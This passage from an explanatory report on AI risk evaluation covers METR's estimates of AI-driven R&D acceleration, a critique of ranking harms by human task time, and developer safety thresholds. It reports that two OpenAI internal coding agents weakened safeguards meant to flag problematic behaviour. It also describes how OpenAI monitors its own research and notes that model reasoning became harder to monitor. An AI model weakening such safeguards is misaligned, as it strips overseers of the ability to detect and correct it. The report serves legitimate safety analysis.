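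METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure for another company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The assessment draws on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

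*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Choosing experiments and finding new ideas

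Researchers often say that agents lack "research taste", the judgment needed to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the part that concerns experiments. A model gets a research problem, such as improving the data used to train another model, and decides which experiments to run. A separate AI agent always writes the code and runs the experiments, so the model's programming skill doesn't affect the comparison.

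Twenty-four human experts worked on the eight problems with the same coding agent. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of one H100 processor. If the best expert on a problem needs 40 hours to reach some score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt.

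The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, measured relative to the expert's, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Models are rapidly getting better at reaching a good result with few experiments, but their best results are improving much more slowly.

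The problems also suit AI, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose ones with quick feedback and easily checked scores. The experts could not use AI to help them think, though they might at work. A real research team also has to decide which problems are worth solving, and the test does not measure that.

Agents did much worse when they had to come up with a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to match the gains from a recently published training technique they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. Epoch has tried this with only one technique, and another might suit the models better.

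*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, also found that agents struggle with open-ended research. Its researchers call their findings tentative and acknowledge being known for taking one side in the debate over self-improving AI.

AI may be catching up with people in coming up with research ideas. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage over AI in ideas.

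### How the remaining human tasks limit the speedup

Suppose agents could do most research tasks and a company could run as many of them as it liked. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates how much research it could then produce. Capability here means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency means how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. The most a company can produce, as a multiple of what its human researchers could do without AI, is:

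ceiling = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, every project needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes 1/(1 − α), the multiplier from the earlier limiting-step calculation. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, which allows some substitution. For example, a team might run more experiments to make up for having less time to choose among them.

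Output stays below the ceiling when the number of agents is limited. The table applies the model to three shares of automated tasks. Each figure gives output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone. "10 times" means the agents supply ten times as much labour as the staff.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Fixed proportions, unlimited agents | Some substitution, 10 times | Some substitution, 100 times | Some substitution, unlimited agents |
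|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 9.9 | 33 | 62 |
| 95% | 20 | 11 | 91 | 2,200 |

Very large speedups require both more agent labour and AI that can do a larger share of the tasks. When AI can do half of the tasks, ten times as much agent labour raises output only from 4.3 to 5.5, because people can't keep up with the rest. Raising AI's share of tasks from 80% to 95% also adds little when agents supply ten times as much labour as the staff, because there aren't enough agents to do all the extra work.

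Tadepalli then asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips or researchers. New ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of research effort has to more than double both the supply of agent labour and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. In the main estimate, the supply of labour grows 2.1-fold, which barely meets the condition, and the ceiling grows about 11-fold. When Tadepalli varied the assumptions across the range of published estimates, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. This figure depends on which estimates were included and on the model being right, so it isn't the probability of runaway progress.

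Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. This result depends heavily on using human time to measure difficulty, which weakens it.

The capability estimate assumes that AI can do every task up to the length given by METR's time horizon and none beyond it. OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% for different kinds of work suggest that length is only part of what makes a research task hard. If some short tasks stay difficult for AI, the share of tasks that only humans can do will shrink more slowly than estimated, and capability could be the tighter limit after all.

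The model also leaves out the computing power needed to train models and run experiments. OpenAI says computing power also limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. In METR's NanoGPT study, experiments made up most of the cost of most runs. Choosing experiments better would reduce the computing power needed, since a researcher with a compute multiplier of 2 gets the same result from half the processor time.

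### Why the two limits work differently

In biology, the limiting step for a novice is physical laboratory work. Running more copies of a model doesn't improve the novice's manual skill, and a project that fails at one essential step produces no weapon. This limit is a much weaker protection against a skilled team, and it could weaken for novices too if models became better at teaching practical skills or laboratory work became more automated.

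In AI research, the limits are the tasks that agents can't yet do and the computing power available for agents and experiments. AI companies employ people who can do those tasks, so a weak step slows the work without stopping it. Partial automation is also useful straight away, since an agent that only monitors training runs still frees researchers for other work. More chips allow both more agents and more experiments.

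Automated AI research can start to cause harm before a model reaches the public. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Faster AI research could also lead sooner to models that give better laboratory advice, which would weaken one of the limits on biological weapons.

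## Whether ranking by human time puts risks in the wrong order

A personalised phishing email takes a skilled person about seven minutes, while an expert would need about 20 hours to take over AISI's simulated company network. A human-time anchor therefore rates the network attack as about 170 times as difficult, and it is easy to assume that the harder task is also the more dangerous one. The argument against this assumption has three premises and a conclusion:

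1. Evaluators often summarise a model's ability by how long the tasks it can do take people.
2. The harm a capability does at scale depends on the cost of each success, the number of successes and the harm each one does.
3. The ratio of what a person costs to what the AI costs varies greatly between tasks.
4. So an order based on human time can differ from an order based on expected harm.

Expected harm is an average in which each possible loss counts in proportion to its probability.

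### An example with $100,000

Suppose offenders have $100,000 to spend on one of two invented crimes:

| | Crime X | Crime Y |
|---|---|---|
| Person's time per success | 15 minutes | 40 hours |
| AI's cost per success | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Harm per success | $50 | $20,000 |
| Successes for $100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Total harm | $50 million | $2 million |

Y takes a person 160 times as long, so human time ranks it first. Expected harm ranks X first by a factor of 25.

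Before AI, ranking by human time would have put the two crimes in the right order. If a person costs $100 an hour, each success costs $25 for X and $4,000 for Y. The same $100,000 budget then buys 4,000 successes at X, which do $200,000 of harm, or 25 at Y, which do $500,000. AI multiplies the harm by each crime's human-relative cost, which is 250 for X and only four for Y.

Small changes to the example put Y back in first place. If the offenders can reach only 20,000 victims, X does just $1 million of harm and uses only $2,000 of their budget, so they could spend the rest on Y.

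Now suppose victims are unlimited again, but each success at Y has a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, perhaps because the attack spreads out of control. Over 100 successes, that raises Y's expected harm by $100 million, to $102 million. But there is only about a 1% chance that the disaster happens. In the other 99% of cases, Y does $2 million of harm, and anyone judging by past losses would think X was the bigger problem. The ranking also depends on the chance of disaster per success, which would be very hard to measure. If it were 0.004% instead of 0.01%, X would rank first again.

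Neither change affects how long the crimes take a person, so ranking by human time puts Y first in every version and gives the right order only by luck.

### Where evaluators use human time

The first premise is true of software and AI research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon as a way to express AI ability in human terms, and Cotra calls this the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. Developers make similar comparisons. Anthropic's published report on Claude Opus 5, for example, compares the model's scores on AI research tasks with what a person achieved in a set time, such as eight or 40 hours (METR, 2026).

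Researchers mostly measure other harms differently, by counting clicks on phishing emails, points on an opinion scale, or novices who finish a laboratory task. Crimes like X therefore tend to be missing from the human-time scale rather than low on it, and someone who follows only the best-known chart of AI progress may overlook them.

In its study of other benchmarks, METR also excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. The workplace assignments that Mertens and colleagues studied, with a pooled slope of about 0.08, would probably fail this test. The rule is sensible, but it removes the kind of work where human time is least useful for predicting whether a model will succeed.

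### What goes into expected harm

The second premise is close to a definition, but it assumes that harms can be added together. People may reasonably disagree about whether a million losses of $50 are as bad as one loss of $50 million, even though the totals are equal.

The larger problem is that researchers have decent estimates of cost per success for several tasks, but very few of harm per success. One estimate of harm comes from the FBI's 2025 figures, in which losses average about $40,000 per complaint that mentions AI. Victims are presumably more likely to report large losses, so a typical successful fraud may do much less harm. Tests of cyber attacks and laboratory skills stop before anyone suffers damage, so they provide no estimate of harm.

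METR designed the time horizon to ignore how many times an agent succeeds, so a one-hour task counts as one hour however often the agent repeats it. That is the right choice for measuring how long a chain of connected steps an agent can manage. But all of the harm from X comes from repetition, which the time horizon doesn't count.

### How much the cost ratio varies

The evidence for the third premise is good when the tasks come from different kinds of work. The human-relative cost was about 50 for phishing clicks and about 3 for a Linux exploit. It was 1.6 when Patwardhan and colleagues had experts review GPT-5's attempts at office tasks until one passed. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that human workers charged $24.79 per task on average, while an agent cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with another. The resulting ratios, about 26 and 10, don't include the cost of checking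 the work. The studies used different models and methods, so the exact figures aren't comparable.

On some tasks, the AI fails no matter how much is spent. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that one of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's employees considered none of the results useful.

The ratio of AI cost to human time may vary much less within a single field. At the upper end of AISI's estimates for software and cyber tasks, the number of tokens an AI needs, and therefore its cost, rises in proportion to human time. Ranking those tasks by human time would then give the same order as ranking them by AI cost.

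Cost also depends on the model and on how the evaluator counts failures. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long command-line tasks. The cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most tasks. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on the tasks it solved, so most of the $838 went on tasks it failed. An estimate based only on successful runs would have understated its cost per solved task by a factor of about eight.

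The ratio can change even within one task. In METR's NanoGPT study (2026), agents beat people only on small budgets.

### How much variation the argument needs

A short formula shows how much the ratio has to vary before the order changes. If money is the only limit on the number of successes, then:

total harm = B × d × r / (w × t)

Here B is the budget, d is the harm per success and r is the human-relative cost. A person takes t hours per success and costs w per hour.

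If r were the same for every task, total harm would depend on d/t, the harm per hour of human work. A task that takes twice as long would rank higher only if it did more than twice the harm, because offenders would get only half as many successes from the same resources. So ranking by human time can put harms in the wrong order even if the third premise is false.

In the example, X does $200 of harm per hour of human work and Y does $500. If their human-relative costs were equal, Y would do 2.5 times as much harm in total. X does more harm than Y once X's human-relative cost is more than 2.5 times Y's. The measured ratios for phishing clicks and the Linux exploit differ by a factor of about 17, so this reversal doesn't require an extreme assumption about costs.

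The example therefore supports only the modest conclusion that the two orders *can* differ. Whether they do differ for real crimes depends mostly on harm per success and the supply of victims, and the example used invented values for both.

### What time horizons are for

METR could reply that it never designed the time horizon to rank harms. Rein, one of the measure's creators, explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that ordinary benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to track progress over many years. METR chose software tasks partly because its main concern is AI that rapidly speeds up AI research. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that the long-run growth rate was among the most important things to estimate and the exact horizon of any particular model was not.

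This is a fair defence of METR, but people also use time horizons to judge danger. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay from 2025, reports METR's suggestion that AI may need a horizon of tens of hours to automate AI research and a horizon of a month to cause catastrophic harm to society. The essay argues that difficulty isn't a single quantity. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three-fifths as hard as developing the theory.

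Some readers of the essay replied that a trend can be useful without a theory behind it. AI developers rely on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, although nobody can fully explain why they hold. This is a good argument for using time horizons to forecast progress on similar tasks, but a weaker one for using them to rank harms, because the data behind the trend cover success at tasks, not harm.

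Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that someone who can solve a simple differential equation may need no longer than someone multiplying 67 by 34, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out because many benchmarks already test it. METR is trying to measure something closer to agency, the ability to carry out a task that needs many actions. But AI that supplies rare expertise can greatly increase the number of people able to commit a crime, and a measure that leaves out expertise won't capture that increase.

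### Abilities that rise together

Time horizons could still be a warning sign of harms they don't measure if a model that improves at software also tends to improve at everything else. There is considerable evidence of such a link. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

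In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It captures about half of that variation and gives every benchmark a positive and fairly similar weight, so it looks like a measure of general capability.

Some of this agreement exists only because the data cover many years. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, which raises every correlation. Models released around the same time may agree much less. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models by release date and tested how much of the variation in their scores on four benchmarks a single factor could explain. The share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for those from September 2024 onwards. In people, it is typically 40–60%. The later group contains only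 four models, and the best models were already close to full marks on some of the benchmarks, so the drop may not be real.

The reason abilities rise together also matters, and Epoch describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so any improvement makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, separate abilities rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them. Epoch also found a weaker pattern, in which Claude models were good at tasks for agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and took it as slight evidence for the contingent world.

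If that is right, someone could improve a harmful skill without much change in general ability. In the persuasion experiments, for example, extra training made a small open model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Skills within one field can also improve unevenly. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on Irregular's short challenges in exploiting flaws, but it was barely better than its predecessor at evading detection.

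Even a perfect correlation, in which a model better at software is also better at phishing and biology, would not show which of these does the most damage or which is already cheap enough to be common. Each harm could become serious at a different level of general ability. A general index is therefore a good reason to test a new model for many harms at once, but it doesn't identify which to deal with first. It may not even predict success at ordinary work, since the two models at the top of Epoch's index did not meet the standard Hong set for an employee.

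### Long tasks and the worst harms

Human time may be a better guide to the harm an AI could do on its own. To seize control of important systems, for example, an AI might have to pursue a plan for months without help, and short tasks can't test that ability.

A simple calculation illustrates the argument, but it can mislead. Suppose a catastrophe would take at least a year of skilled work, or 2,000 hours. In 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about two hours, which is about 1,000 times too short. Closing that gap would take about ten doublings, or five years at one doubling every six months.

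The calculation's weak point is its assumption that 2,000 hours of work is one 2,000-hour task. A model can write a billion words of fiction, which would take a person far more than a year, by writing many short pieces. The relevant length is that of the longest part of the project that nobody can divide. Simultaneous attacks on power grids in many countries might take decades of human work in total without containing a single part that takes one person a year. The calculation also leaves out misuse, in which people could do the parts the AI can't.

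METR (2026) used long tasks to judge Claude Mythos 5's autonomy before release, giving the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, so the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its ability. METR still concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. Mythos 5 had also made poor choices about what to measure and prioritise in a more open-ended research task.

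This objection holds for harms that an AI would have to cause alone, through a long project that can't be divided. For those, a short time horizon is evidence of safety if the tasks used to measure it resemble the project. It is much weaker evidence about crimes that consist of many short tasks, or that people and AI commit together.

### Rough estimates of harm

Another objection is that ranking by expected harm relies on guesswork, while anyone can time people at a task and repeat the measurement. Human timings have errors too. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But an estimate of harm per success could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and people may be tempted to adjust it to get the conclusion they want.

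Rough estimates can still separate harms that are far apart. Suppose the estimates in the example are typically off by a factor of ten for harm and a factor of two for cost. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, X's estimated 25-fold lead would be in the right direction about 83% of the time. A twofold lead would be in the right direction only 58% of the time.

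More precise timings don't solve this problem, because they only measure how long people take. Y would still rank ahead of X by a factor of 160 even if the timings were perfect.

The objection is strongest for rare catastrophes. There are no past losses to help estimate a 0.01% chance of a $10 billion disaster, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. Evaluators may do better to assess such harms separately, by judging how close models are to enabling them, than to trust a calculated total.

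### Errors of order, level and timing

Judging AI risks by how long tasks take humans can lead to three kinds of error, which have different remedies. We might put the wrong harm first (an error of order), rank the harms correctly but misjudge their size (an error of level), or wrongly predict when AI will gain an ability (an error of timing).

If every human timing were 2.3 times too long, every time horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the order of tasks and models would not change. Token caps can also cause large errors in the absolute length of time horizons, as AISI's cyber tests showed.

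Forecasts based on time horizons can have large timing errors. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By early March, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. Longer-range forecasts are even less certain. According to METR, changing one assumption in a well-known model of AI progress, about how quickly horizon growth accelerates, can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

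Cost can also cause errors about when a risk will arrive. If Ord were right that the hourly cost of agents is rising, an ability would appear on METR's chart before most offenders could afford to use it, but the reanalysis of METR's data suggests that this hasn't happened so far.

More accurate measurements of human time, longer tasks and larger token budgets can reduce errors in estimates of level and timing. They can't put risks X and Y in the right order, because that order depends on costs, victims and losses that a time horizon doesn't include.

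Human time is more useful for predicting which ability will arrive first. Crime Y takes a human 160 times as long as crime X, or 7.3 doublings. At the four-month doubling time that Rein gave on AXRP for models since 2024, AI would be able to commit X about 29 months before Y. A short human time is therefore a reason to expect a crime early, but not a reason to think it harmless. Human time doesn't reliably predict this order across different kinds of work, since AI time horizons for computer use were once 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming.

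The anchor therefore supports some rankings much better than others:

| What someone wants to rank | Does human time support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by ability at similar software tasks | Yes, unless they are close | The scale matches other estimates of programming ability |
| Similar tasks, by when AI will manage them | Mostly | Success usually falls as human time rises, but easy checking can matter more |
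| Models, by ability to complete long projects alone | Partly | Test tasks are tidier than real projects, and the best models now complete most of them |
| Different kinds of work, by difficulty for AI | No | A short task in one field can be harder than a long one in another |
| Crimes or other harms, by expected harm | No | It leaves out AI costs, the number of victims and the size of losses |

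## How safety policies set thresholds and what would suit uneven models

AI developers mostly don't use human time to set their formal danger thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy that lists dangerous abilities and sets a threshold for each one, the level of ability that calls for stronger precautions. The table covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI uses two levels. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical ability could open new ones.

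| Policy | Dangerous ability | What the threshold compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping to make known chemical or biological weapons | What people with a basic technical background could do without it |
| Anthropic | Helping to develop new ones | One of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Anthropic | Sabotage by AI that people rely on in high-stakes work | Nothing human |
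| Anthropic | Automating AI research | Its entire research staff, or twice the normal rate of AI progress |
| OpenAI, High | Biology and chemistry | What novices could do with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Biology and chemistry | An expert working on a new threat, or nothing human if the model does all the work |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Cyber attacks | Nothing human |
| OpenAI, High | Self-improvement | A capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |
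| OpenAI, Critical | Self-improvement | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 rate of progress |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the framework would change, but the company still used these levels in November.

None of the thresholds is based on how long a task takes a person. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement involves time, but it is the calendar time a whole company needs to produce a new generation of models. Anthropic did use human time in an early version of its policy, when it tested autonomy against a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours (Anthropic, 2026).

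Unevenness affects Anthropic's two conditions for automated research differently. The first, replacing the whole research staff, requires models to do every part of the work, so their weakest ability determines when they meet it. The second, doubling the rate of progress, could be met much sooner, while people still did the steps that AI does badly. The first condition also allows models to cost up to five times as much as the staff, which is a human-relative cost of only 0.2.

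### Separate ratings and the harms they leave out

Both companies assess each danger separately, so they don't need to rank the dangers against each other. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical for cyber attacks and High for biology and chemistry, but that only Astra is High for self-improvement. A single danger score would not show that the difference is in self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) even has different sets of tests for High and Critical biological ability.

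Separate ratings don't help with a harm that isn't on the list. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The danger must also be new, although an old harm counts as new if AI makes it possible at a larger scale or a lower cost. The rule on newness suits cheap, repeated crimes, but the severity threshold excludes most of them. Victims of all online crime reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025, about a tenth of $200 billion, the lowest figure that "hundreds of billions" could mean. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework for the same reason and handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

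Other frameworks do cover persuasion. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under that version of its framework, the company assesses weapons risk by how much a model helps people with low to medium resources, and automated research by whether a model could do a whole research team's work at a comparable cost. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as a risk, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, but leaves developers to define their own risk levels.

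Companies also make some decisions that their formal thresholds don't cover. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyber attacks, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its cyber ability.

### Human baselines in system cards

Human time also appears in the evidence that developers use to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework contains little about the tests, so outsiders have to look for details in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

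The card for Claude Opus 5, for example, contains the eight-hour and 40-hour human baselines mentioned earlier. METR explains that an evaluator can pass a model on a task if it beats the person's score. Suppose a person makes a program twice as fast in eight hours and three times as fast in 40. A model that makes it 2.1 times as fast and one that makes it 2.9 times as fast would both pass the eight-hour baseline and fail the 40-hour one, although the second is far better. METR's alternative is to measure the person's progress throughout and work out how long the person would need to match each model. This uses more of the information in the score but takes more measurement.

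A list of passes and failures also can't show whether a model has reached Anthropic's threshold, because the threshold depends on cost. At $150 an hour, 40 hours of human work cost $6,000. A model that beats the baseline for $60 has a human-relative cost of 100, whereas one that beats it for $30,000 is at the limit of Anthropic's factor of five.

The other condition, a doubled rate of progress, is also hard to judge. METR's October estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is too imprecise to show whether progress has doubled. METR also measured well-defined tasks, while the policy refers to AI ability as a whole. The policy further requires that even faster progress seem likely to follow. In February, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

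### Tests that suit uneven models

Running a test at several token budgets helps distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. AISI does this and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", one large enough that extra computing power no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. No model completed AISI's simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have scored zero on a test capped at 10 million.

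Testing with large token budgets is expensive. Five attempts at each of AISI's 78 cyber tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 19.5 billion tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that is $19,500, compared with $975 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A performance curve that looks flat can also start rising again at a larger, untested budget. AISI is looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

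When successes are common, reporting cost per success beside the success rate takes almost no extra work, because evaluators already record both tokens and results. Cost per success is harder to estimate when successes are rare. If 300 attempts cost $5 each and three succeed, the estimated cost per success is $500, but the true figure could be anywhere from about $170 to $2,400. If none succeed, the evaluator can say only that the figure is probably above $500, which is still more useful than calling the task impossible.

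For crimes in which one failure exposes the offender, reliability matters more than the average cost. METR suggests counting the "nines" in a success rate, so that 90% has one and 99% has two. An offender who succeeds 95% of the time fails about once in 20 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 at a 99.9% success rate.

Evaluators can also test each stage of a threat and identify the one that most limits success. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from forming an idea to releasing a biological agent. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success at four stages of a project and 10% at the fifth. The average is 66%, but the whole project succeeds only 4% of the time. Raising the weak stage to 80% would increase that to 33%, while raising one of the others to 100% would increase it only to 5%.

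Testing each stage separately is expensive because experts have to design every test, and it misses mistakes that happen when one stage's results feed into the next. A test of the whole workflow can catch those mistakes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan checks on its first results. The test was simulated, so it couldn't measure manual skill.

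Trials of people with AI help are the most direct way to measure uplift, but they need many participants when success is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group. If each worked as long as Active Site's participants, the trial would take about 134,000 hours of their time. Developers can't repeat that for every model, and newer models would probably be out before the results. Trials therefore make most sense as an occasional check on quicker tests. OpenAI's framework similarly puts automated tests first and uses slower studies, including laboratory trials, to check their findings.

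### Tasks that no person can do

If no person can reach a score at any price, the human-relative cost is undefined. METR's simplest alternative is to compare what different models spend to reach the same score. If one model needs $400 and its successor needs $50, the cost has fallen eightfold, regardless of human performance. But the score may mean little unless it corresponds to some real-world result.

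Evaluators could also check a model's answers against unpublished facts. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. This needs no human baseline, and the model can't have seen the answers in training. But with only 21 results, a model that got 15 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 89%. Finding more unpublished results takes effort, and each is usable only until someone publishes it.

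A third way to measure a model's ability is to test it on real software. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, during expert-led testing, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them. A working exploit proves the ability without any comparison to people. But such tests depend on skilled staff, and a failure might mean only that the software had no flaw to find.

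### When to reassess a released model

A fall in price can make a model more dangerous even if the model itself doesn't change. OpenAI's framework calls for new tests after a significant change in how people can use a model, such as publishing its weights or adding major features, but it doesn't mention price. Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its public models every three to six months, which gives it a regular chance to notice the added risk. If prices fall tenfold a year, they fall about threefold between reports six months apart.

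Consider a harmful act that costs $1,000 per success today:

| Time | If the whole cost falls tenfold a year | If $100 of it is human work that stays at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| After one year | $100 | $190 |
| After two years | $10 | $109 |

If an offender gains $200 from each success, the act becomes profitable after about eight months in the first case and 11 in the second. After two years, a budget of $100,000 would buy 10,000 successes in the first case but only about 900 in the second. An evaluator who knows which costs are for human labor can therefore make a much better forecast.

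The rate of decline matters just as much. If the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found, the $1,000 would become about $6 after two years. At the 52% yearly fall in Zhu's quality-adjusted index, it would become about $230. The price of any one model falls only about 10% a year, which would leave the cost at $810. Most of the danger therefore comes from other models that offer the same ability for less. Developers should recalculate the cost of the harmful act using the cheapest model that can do it, rather than considering only their own.

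If evaluators recorded how many tokens a success takes, they can recalculate its cost when token prices change without running a new test. They need a new test when lower prices let malicious users buy more tokens than earlier tests allowed. For example, $500 buys 50 million tokens at $10 per million and 500 million at $1 per million.

Better tools are another reason to retest, because they can let the same model do more. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what a model can do and reassesses its tests when new methods appear. But frequent testing can leave teams too little time for thorough work, which is why Anthropic lengthened the interval between required full assessments from three months of improvements to a model to six.

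The third reason is that another system solves the limiting step. In the five-stage example, a second model that succeeds 80% of the time at the weak stage would raise the whole project's chance of success from 4% to 33%. Tests of either model alone would not show the increase. An evaluator who has identified the limiting step can test new systems on that step first, which takes far less work than repeating every test.

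### Choosing precautions

Restricting access to a model makes sense when the model can do things that would otherwise require rare expertise, because it limits how many people can attempt an attack. The restriction helps defenders most if it lasts long enough for them to install security fixes. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to all paying ChatGPT users within days, but organisations take a median of 43 days to install a security fix.

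Usage caps should count the unit that best limits the misuse they target. A cap of 10 million tokens a day would stretch a 30-million-token network attack over three days, but it would still allow 5,000 scam emails a day at 2,000 tokens each. A limit on messages or recipients would do more against fraud. Offenders can get around either kind of cap by opening more accounts or running an open-weight model.

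Monitoring works best on long attacks because there is more time to detect and stop them. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". OpenAI's monitoring of its own research aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of flagging concerning activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a mistake before they should pause the work. If similar monitoring flagged a five-hour attack in the first hour, the attack could be stopped with about three hours left. But an agent that writes a scam email every 45 seconds could send 80 emails in the hour between the flag and the pause.

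OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Like OpenAI, other developers can save money by checking everything with a cheap detector and sending only suspicious cases to more expensive ones. Monitoring also depends partly on models producing readable reasoning, and InfoQ reports that this reasoning became substantially harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra.

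Delay makes most sense when a single success could be catastrophic or when safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. By 18 August, after both this announcement and the attempted break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and set out stronger safeguards for release.

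Whether a delay reduces risk also depends on other developers. The first version of Anthropic's policy promised a pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version promises a delay only in certain cases, for example when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Even if a developer has a lead, a six-month delay gives defenders less than six extra months if an open-weight model with the same ability comes out four months into the delay.
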